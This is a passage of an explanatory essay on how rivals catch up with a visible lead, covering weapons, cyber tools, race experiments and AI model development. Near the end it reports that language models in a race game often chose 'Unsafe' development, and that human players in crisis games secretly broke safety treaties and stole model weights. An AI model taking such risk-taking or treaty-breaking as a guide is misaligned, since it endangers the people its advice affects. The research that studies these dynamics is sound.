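Krieger's study is unusual because it uses the date on which news came out that a competitor had given up. He could compare the same firm's decisions before and after that date, and compare firms working on the same approach with firms to which the news was irrelevant. Most of the other studies record what rivals spent or which programmes they had, but not what each knew about the other or when.

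This matters most for secret weapons. A researcher who dates the American nuclear lead from Hiroshima will record that the Soviet project began before any nuclear rival was visible. Dating the lead from the British report that reached Moscow in 1941 is equally correct, but makes the project a response within a year. The opposite error is also possible, since a data set of actual missiles would make the American build-up of the early 1960s look like a response to almost nothing.

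Annual data are also too coarse to show quick decisions. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, for example, and annual data can't show which tested first. Total spending may also stay the same when a government moves its best engineers from one project to another. The studies can therefore detect a long hostile relationship much better than the effect of one test or announcement. To isolate that effect, a researcher would need a gap that became visible suddenly, records of when each rival learned of it, and similar rivals that did not learn of it.

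## Copying hardware and copying code

A follower may learn of a lead at once and still take decades to match it, because it has to copy more than the weapon. In January 1910 Brazil received a dreadnought, before France, Italy or Russia had one. A British shipyard had built it, and British engineers were still on board to maintain the machinery. That November the sailors mutinied against flogging, seized the ship and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro.

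Brazil had bought the finished weapon, but it lacked much of the know-how to make and maintain one, and its navy was not yet organised to use one well. A follower can have the weapon, the know-how or the organisation without the other two, and some of these are much easier to copy than others.

### The cost of buying and the cost of reorganising

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory. It starts from a "demonstration point", the first action by a leader, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, that shows others what an innovation can do. How fast the innovation then spreads depends partly on its financial cost, which tends to be lower if the technology also has civilian uses, and partly on how much a military must change the way it trains and fights. According to a book review in the Yale Review of International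 Studies, Horowitz judges a military's capacity to change by how broadly it defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without losing a major war or seeing its government replaced.

Horowitz expects expensive innovations to favour countries that are already strong, and innovations that require reorganisation to give the first user a longer lead. He rates the all-big-gun battleship as moderate in both cost and the reorganisation it required. It spread fast, and by 1914 about a dozen countries owned or had ordered one. Their navies already had officers and tactics for battleships, and a country without a suitable shipyard could order from abroad.

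The aircraft carrier spread slowly. It is very expensive, and its pilots, deck crews and escort ships have to learn to work together. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy, the world's best at using battleships, first saw carriers as bases for planes that would spot targets for the big guns. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) recounts how the Japanese and American navies turned them into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union had money and naval experts but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book. China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and commissioned it in 2012. Its first carrier with catapults, which can launch heavier aircraft, entered service in November 2025.

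Organisational capacity is hard to measure. If a researcher infers that a navy had enough of it because the navy succeeded, the theory does not explain that success. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies also complains that Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that the smaller French and British ships do not count. Under a looser definition, the carrier spread faster. The theory leaves out how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea wanted nuclear weapons enough to build them despite having one of the world's poorest economies.

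Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing. In FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), he argues that the tactic, though cheap, is hard to organise. Al-Qaeda had money and willing members but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah. Gilli and Gilli re-examined this case in *The spread of military innovations* and found that it did not support the theory. They think groups took up the tactic largely because they faced enemies with much better technology.

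### Why complexity made imitation harder

In a later article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli put more weight on know-how. They argue that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that a follower now gains little by copying. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with another. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software has also grown, from about 1,000 lines in the American F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

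A follower needs laboratories, precise machine tools and experienced staff before it can use a foreign design. These used to be easier to improvise. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce delivered reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. By contrast, when an American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought better machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba, with controls from Kongsberg of Norway.

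The propellers also fit a qualification in Gilli and Gilli's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), which found that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve.

Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. When the United States began to refurbish its Trident missile warheads, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it had left. Recovering the process took about ten years. Gilli and Gilli put the cost at $69 million in one account and more than $90 million in the other. Knowledge of a large project is also spread among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could describe only a small part of it.

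### The dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's copy of the *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to copy the F-22, an American stealth fighter, which is very hard to detect by radar.

| | German dreadnoughts | China's J-20 fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon in service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's version in service | 1909 | 2017 |
| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and mostly unused | About 50 terabytes of stolen data, including stealth fighter designs |
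| Result, according to Gilli and Gilli | Equal to British ships or better | Inferior to the F-22 |

Germany caught up despite its mistakes. Admiral Tirpitz had obstructed research on turbines, yet by 1911 even German firms without foreign partners were building good ones. According to Gilli and Gilli, 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

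China had far more help. Besides the stolen files, it had the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and a licence to build Russian fighters. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft entered service with an older, weaker one. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved only 14 to 20 per cent on each aircraft, though the prices they quote ($100–120 million for a J-20, $143 million for an F-22) imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

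Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, questioned the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The *Dreadnought* mostly recombined existing technology, so it was easier to copy than something really new. Farley thought guided weapons would be a fairer test, and China had mastered those much better than stealth. He also noted that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states legally acquire weapons and the technology behind them. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the type of innovation matters, but much less than the growth in complexity over 150 years.

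The two followers also started from different places. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, with excellent steel and chemical firms. China in the 1990s was poor and had built only combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Its slower progress could therefore reflect a weaker start as well as a harder task, and two cases can't separate these explanations. Gilli and Gilli offer one piece of evidence that avoids this problem, a 2017 US Air Force estimate that restarting F-22 production after a six-year break would cost $10 billion, even though the United States had designed the aircraft itself.

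### How the forecast has fared

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily copy advanced American weapons or erode the American lead any time soon, though they did not say it was bound to fail. By late 2025 outside analysts put the J-20 fleet at roughly 300, more than the number of F-22s ever built, although the United States and its allies also had more than 1,000 F-35s. China had also launched a second stealth fighter, the J-35, from a carrier. Photographs from December 2024 showed two new tailless Chinese aircraft, which many analysts took to be next-generation prototypes.

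It is harder to tell how good these aircraft are. According to an article in War on the Rocks, looking at an aircraft can reveal obvious design mistakes but not how visible it is to radar. An analysis published by a US Air Force institute in June 2026 still found engine reliability problems that limited how often the J-20 and the older J-10 could fly. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), the analyst, Major Derek Ecklebe, thinks the J-35 reproduces features of the F-35 but its designers put hardware ahead of adaptable software and up-to-date tactics. He also thinks Chinese experts see stealth mainly as technology, while the Americans treat it as one part of a larger way of fighting. His view comes from the rival air force, but 19FortyFive likewise contrasts China's fast production with its lack of combat experience.

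The best combat evidence on Chinese fighters comes from the J-10, which is not a stealth aircraft. In May 2025 Pakistan used J-10s armed with Chinese missiles to shoot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, according to American officials quoted by Reuters. The shootdown suggests that China can make a competitive aircraft and missile, but not that its stealth fighters match American ones.

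So Gilli and Gilli were right that espionage would not be a quick way to match the F-22. But a country that copies slowly can still become a formidable military power. In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, even though advanced systems remain hard to copy. *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) reaches a more sweeping conclusion, but it measures national power as a whole, not whether China can build an equal fighter.

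### China's answer to the Gulf War

China has done better with missiles, as Farley said, and the Gulf War gave it a strong reason to build them. In January 1991 the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq, whose large army relied mainly on Soviet and Chinese equipment. Stealth aircraft struck Baghdad night after night without loss. The bombing went on for more than five weeks, and the ground war that followed took 100 hours. Chinese officers could see that their own forces, which had similar equipment, would be in trouble against the Americans.

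In January 1993 China's leaders adopted a new strategy of preparing for local wars fought with high technology. In *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese military strategy, M. Taylor Fravel traces this change to the 1991 Gulf War and attributes the two-year delay to divisions in the Communist Party after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

China did not match the stealth aircraft until 2017, twenty-six years after the war, but it developed a counter sooner. The American admiral commanding in the Pacific judged that by the end of 2010 China had an early operational version of the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers. Other missiles threaten the air bases that American fighters would need in a war over Taiwan. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles.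 China had become the leader in this class of weapon, as the United States had no land-based ballistic missiles of those ranges. A treaty with the Soviet Union had prohibited them until 2019.

Christensen, in *Posing Problems without Catching Up*, argued that China could seriously challenge the United States in Asia without equalling its overall military power or technology. China's missiles support his argument, though nobody knows how many would hit a moving carrier in a real war. Its defences against stealth are similarly untested. Ecklebe says that China's low-frequency radars lack accuracy and filter out clutter poorly. He worries more about how well China links its radars, satellites and missiles. Iraq had nothing comparable in 1991, and The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* adds that China would have aircraft and ships nearly as good as the American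 ones.

China was already testing the DF-15, a conventional short-range missile, in the late 1980s, before the Gulf War. It also had later reasons to hurry, including the carriers the United States sent towards Taiwan in 1996 and the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The war probably explains China's new strategy of 1993 better than it explains any particular missile.

### Stuxnet and Iran

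A rival that steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but a stolen computer file may already be the weapon. In June 2010 a Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had been sabotaging centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel made the worm, though neither has officially admitted it.

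Others could reuse only part of Stuxnet. Within weeks, criminals were spreading their own malware through one of the Windows flaws it had used. But the code that damaged centrifuges was written for the equipment at one plant, and its makers had reportedly tested it on real machines. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay concluded that such an attack takes so much intelligence and preparation that it favours strong states over weak ones.

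Many commentators say that Stuxnet provoked Iran into building its own cyber force, and Iran did become more active afterwards. It set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. That August, an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Iranian hackers also disrupted the websites of American banks. An American intelligence memo from 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden, noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months before Aramco and that Iran had shown it could learn from others.

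But Iran, like the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, had started earlier. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army hijacked Twitter's home page in December 2009, six months before anyone publicly identified Stuxnet. The government had also expanded its online surveillance after mass protests that summer. Stuxnet may have led Iran to spend more and target foreign companies, but the attack on its oil industry and tighter sanctions may also have done so.

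### Weapons reused within weeks

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying. Microsoft had fixed the most important flaws a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update.

Four weeks after the leak, WannaCry used one of the tools to spread by itself. It locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, demanded ransoms, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. On 27 June, less than eleven weeks after the leak, NotPetya struck Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, using the leaked tools along with other methods. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

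China took twelve years to field its answer to the F-22, while North Korea apparently put an American cyber tool to use in four weeks. But North Korea had acquired only that tool, and used it clumsily. A British researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address he found in the code. The attackers had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and collected only about $140,000. By contrast, the Russians had already broken into the company behind a widely used Ukrainian accounting program, and sent out NotPetya through the program's updates. The leak gave them a better way to spread inside a network, but it did not give them their initial access.

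### What a lasting cyber force needs

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber forces, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons are unusually short-lived. Once defenders discover a tool, they can fix the flaw it exploits or learn to recognise the tool, and the attacker needs a new one. In *No Shortcuts* (2022) he lists what a state needs to sustain cyber operations: people, ways to exploit software flaws, tools, infrastructure such as servers and training networks, and an organisation to coordinate them. He considers people the most important. A force needs programmers and hackers, but also testers, administrators, lawyers, and analysts who understand the target.

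Suppose, for illustration, that a follower steals 20 working tools and that defenders make a quarter of the remaining ones useless each year. After five years, the follower has about five left. If it could also produce five new tools a year, it would still have 20. A theft therefore narrows the gap only temporarily unless the follower can replace the tools it loses.

Some of these tools last for years. A 2017 RAND study found that the secret software flaws in its sample, and the exploits for them, lasted almost seven years on average before they became public. The leaked NSA tools kept working for years against computers whose owners had not updated them, but they lost most of their value against careful targets, which are often the ones a military most wants to reach.

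Software tools are easy to copy. A copy may also pass on some of the know-how, because a skilled programmer can study how the tool works and adapt it. The ability to keep finding new flaws is much harder to copy, and so is an organisation that can choose a target, break in and stay unnoticed. Similarly, Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly if armed forces can adapt commercial programs, and slowly if they need specialised military research or more computing power than most countries can afford.

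### How use gives a weapon away

A rival may not need to wait for a leak to copy code. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had used a variant of one of the NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec found no sign that the group had the rest of the NSA's collection. It suggested that Buckeye might have recorded an American attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording, although theft from a badly protected server was also possible. Check Point, another security company, examined Buckeye's code later that year and also favoured the first explanation, but neither company could prove it.

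If they are right, the Americans handed over the tool by using it. Using a physical weapon can also expose it to rivals, as happened with the F-117 in Serbia, but China received a wreck and still had to learn how to make the materials. A cyber tool may reach the victim's computer in working order, and the victim can keep it. The leader can lower the risk by using a tool rarely and against few targets. The NSA reportedly used the tool behind WannaCry for more than five years before losing control of it. But Stuxnet spread to computers far from Natanz, and security researchers found it on them.

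## Experiments, AI players and crisis games

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can decide what each player sees, record every choice and repeat the same race many times. The players compete for small sums under the experimenter's rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do. It can still show whether people respond to a rival as formal models assume.

### A race for two pounds

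Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online, each of whom ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They then saw each other's choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

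Players also earned a few points in each round:

| Player's choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development was faster and paid better, but a winner who had used it could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers did not.

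Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7. But if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, an Unsafe choice never causes a disaster for both players.

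Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's choice in a separate gambling task to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and choices in the gambling task predicted almost nothing about how often people chose Unsafe.

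They added the group with a maximum of 10 per cent later, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at that level. That group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after allowing for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

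### Copying the rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. They call this analysis exploratory because they had not planned it in advance and searching for many patterns can turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would therefore choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. Players also tended to respond to restraint with restraint, which keeps both firms pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

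The size of this effect depends on the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the statistical model they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe play. In that model, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor was the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe tended to go back to Safe. The partners were strangers, so any lasting similarity between them probably developed as they played. Both analyses may therefore reflect mutual influence and differ mainly in how much the latest move matters.

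### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The evidence for the claim in the experiment's title is weaker, and it depends on what the player has just done. The following figures come from the most detailed of six versions of the exploratory analysis and compare a player one step behind with one who is level.

| Choices in the last round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
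| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

The increase after both players chose Safe is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead were slightly, but not reliably, more likely to choose Unsafe. The title's claim therefore has some support for players who have just been cautious and none for those who have just taken a risk.

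One reason for the reversal may be that Unsafe choices put players ahead. Players who like taking risks will tend to be in front and to keep taking risks, even if position has no effect on anyone's choices. To separate the effect of position from that of risk appetite, the experimenters would have had to give randomly chosen players a head start.

The rules also gave followers a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments from Unsafe development at no risk, whereas a real company that falls behind can still have an accident. Given this incentive, it is surprising that the effect of falling behind was not stronger.

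Every player could see the rival's choices and progress, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have done without that information. Researchers could measure the effect of a visible gap by running the same race and hiding the rival's progress from half of the pairs.

### Followers in patent-race experiments

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave some players a head start. In a Montreal laboratory, 94 people took part in 470 two-player races. The first player to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round a player could invest nothing, one unit or two, and the second unit cost three times as much as the first. If both invested, each gained an extra point because some knowledge leaked between them.

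In theory, a follower at least two points behind should give up, as in the patent-race models described earlier. The leader should then invest one unit a round until it wins, while level players should invest two. The average investments in the experiment followed the same order but were less extreme:

| Position at the start of the round | Long race | Short race |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
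| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of their races. The visible gap seems to have discouraged followers, but many kept investing when they had little chance of winning. Followers invested about one unit more after a round in which they had gained the extra point. Learning from the leader may have encouraged them, but they gained the point only if they had invested in that round, so the difference may only reflect which followers had not given up.

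Followers were less likely to give up in an older experiment. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with luck, which predicts that leaders will generally invest more than followers. Leaders invested no more than followers did, unless the followers were far behind, and races did not become one-sided as the gap widened. Luck may explain part of the difference from Kassab and Xie's results, because their players advanced by a fixed amount for each unit they invested and so could not hope for a lucky breakthrough.

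Kassab and Xie also summarise an experiment that Silipo published in 2005, in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This suggests that level rivals may not keep pacing when a large prize seems close.

Followers in these patent races decided how much to spend, while followers in the 2026 experiment decided how much risk to take. A follower may well spend less while taking more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning. An AI company that falls behind could cut its research budget and also test its next model less before release.

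### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the race 30 times each, with the same model on both sides. They compared the results with the human players' choices. They also fitted a statistical model to each set of decisions to find which information best predicted an Unsafe choice after the first round.

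| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

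(The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was about as willing to choose Unsafe as the other Gemini models.)

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but Pham and colleagues could not identify why. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. People's choices changed far less with the risk. They were also hard to predict, so the rival's last move explains only a small part of them.

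People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three, all made up mostly of Safe moves.

The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues told them to play as executives with one of six levels of risk tolerance. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The people who had made the most and least cautious choices in the gambling task differed by only about five points. The two comparisons measure different things, because the gambling task recorded people's existing attitudes, while the researchers told the models how to behave. Still, a model could give bolder advice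 to an official who describes a situation in bold terms.

These results matter if governments or companies ask language models how to respond to a rival's lead. One model might recommend matching the rival where another recommends restraint, and an official might not know that the choice of model had determined the recommendation. Asking the same model ten times would probably not give as wide a range of views as asking ten human advisers. If two rival governments relied on models that tend to take risks when the other side does, each could receive advice that made the other's advice seem correct. But the models in this experiment played a simple game against copies of themselves, and nobody asked them to advise a person.

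It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the players' positions only 22 per cent of the time. In another test with Qwen, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and presented the game through several stories. The choice of story affected the model's moves only when P meant Safe. A model that reacts to such details is not a reliable guide to the strategy of a race.

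### Teams in simulated AI races

Teams in a crisis game can choose from many more than two actions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams typically play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose two policy actions and decide what AI research to pay for, and they may keep either secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

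Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, academics and groups from think tanks, insurers and AI companies. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. None of the listed sessions took place in China, and about half were in Britain, so the players who acted as China's leaders may often have behaved as outsiders imagine those leaders would.

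Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how often things happened in words instead of counts:

| What teams did | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| States competed by backing companies | Most games |
| States competed directly, usually after taking control of companies or forming partnerships with them | A large minority of games |
| Teams used underhand methods in secret while condemning them in public | Most games |
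| More than one team built radically transformative AI on the last turn | Often |
| The losing side in a race used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI | Often |
| Last-minute talks failed to satisfy both states | Usually |

The games suggest that a visible advance can prompt rivals to match it. After one team or the facilitator announced a basic research breakthrough, several companies would put their effort into building the final system, which helps to explain why more than one often succeeded on the last turn. Matching was risky because the facilitator rolled dice to decide whether each system was safe, and a single unsafe one could spoil the outcome for everyone.

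Teams that kept their research secret still faced this competition. Governments and companies hacked their rivals, and the theft of model weights or research methods was among the most common events in the games. Some states also bribed a rival's employees. Whether a secret project succeeded therefore often depended on who was better at hacking or at defending against it. Cutting off the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it.

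Players usually began serious bargaining too late, hurrying into talks as one state approached the final technology. Even when the two governments signed an agreement, one of them often broke it. The best results came when states recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator normally rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe, so good diplomacy could still end in disaster.

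The frequency of military attacks in the game should not be taken as a forecast, because players who start a simulated war face no real casualties. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that real governments had seldom struck nuclear sites in peacetime. It may still be true that a side about to lose everything will consider force, as the game suggests and Fearon's model implies.

The people who wrote the rules also judged the players' moves and later summarised the results. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the frequent races less informative than they appear. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and intended the game mainly for teaching.

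The fate of the agreements is more revealing, because the players devised many of them themselves. In one example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty that banned it from advancing AI until the necessary safety research was complete, then continued in secret. This was possible because the game lets any team hide its research from the others. The facilitator sees every hidden move, but no team can send real inspectors into another team's laboratory. The game can show how people behave when they think they can cheat, but not whether a particular inspection system would catch them.

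## How quickly AI developers match a visible lead

In *Intelligence Rising*, the facilitator decides how fast a team can catch up with its rivals. Outside the game, developers release models on known dates and researchers give many of them the same tests, so it is easier to measure how long rivals take to match a lead in AI than in most weapons. That time has ranged from more than a year to sixteen days, partly because followers catch up in different ways. A follower may already be building something similar when the lead becomes visible. It can also read about the leader's methods, hire its staff, download publicly released weights, train its own model to imitate the leader's, or steal the leader's weights.

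None of these routes supplies computing power, which developers need to test ideas, train a large model and run it for customers. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. A better algorithm doesn't close such a gap if both sides can use it.

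### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the design, size and training of its language model GPT-3, but it did not release the weights. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, traces how others caught up. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a larger model called Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the paper. Organisations that could not train such a model waited two years, until Meta offered researchers the weights of its OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size. A published method saves followers much of the search for something that works, but they still have to pay for the training.

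OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and three rivals followed within four months. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later, and Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. All three had already been working on language models. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and Anthropic had finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back. ChatGPT's success seems to have affected these companies' willingness to release models more than their ability to build them.

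Staff who leave a developer can also take knowledge with them. Several of the people who had developed GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Experienced engineers know which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, and much of this never appears in a paper. Gilli and Gilli found that this kind of tacit knowledge was very hard to steal from weapons makers. Anthropic's founders could not take OpenAI's computers, though, and had to raise money for their own.

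Staff also move from trailing companies to leading ones, which can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem in many written steps before it answered. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and its developer rewards the good ones. It also reported that the model did better with more training and more time to work on each answer, but it hid the written steps from users.

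DeepSeek showed a trial version of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025. The response took four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. It also reports that more than a year passed before anyone released the weights of a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek had already introduced the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's announcement showed that the general approach worked on a large scale. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. Several other developers also produced reasoning models within months of o1. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's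 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Followers can also save computing power by learning from the leader. Epoch roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still have to find out for themselves what works, even after reading about other developers' methods.

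### Released and stolen weights

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so anyone with enough hardware could immediately run and adapt the model. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek". Many Chinese companies came close to the best open models in only about six months.

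The closest well-known case to the theft of model weights is the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A programmer soon ran the smallest version on a laptop, though today's largest models need many specialised chips. Theft could also give a follower a model that the leader has never released, which the follower could not get by reading papers or questioning a public chatbot.

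### How distillation works

A follower that wants to distil a leader's model usually takes these steps:

1. The follower starts with a model that it has built or downloaded.
2. It collects a large number of questions, such as programming tasks and mathematics problems.
3. It sends them to the leader's model through the service that the leader sells to customers.
4. It saves the answers and removes bad ones, for instance by running the computer code to see if it works.
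5. It trains its own model on the answers, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what the leader's model wrote.
6. It tests the result, looks for weak subjects and asks more questions about them.

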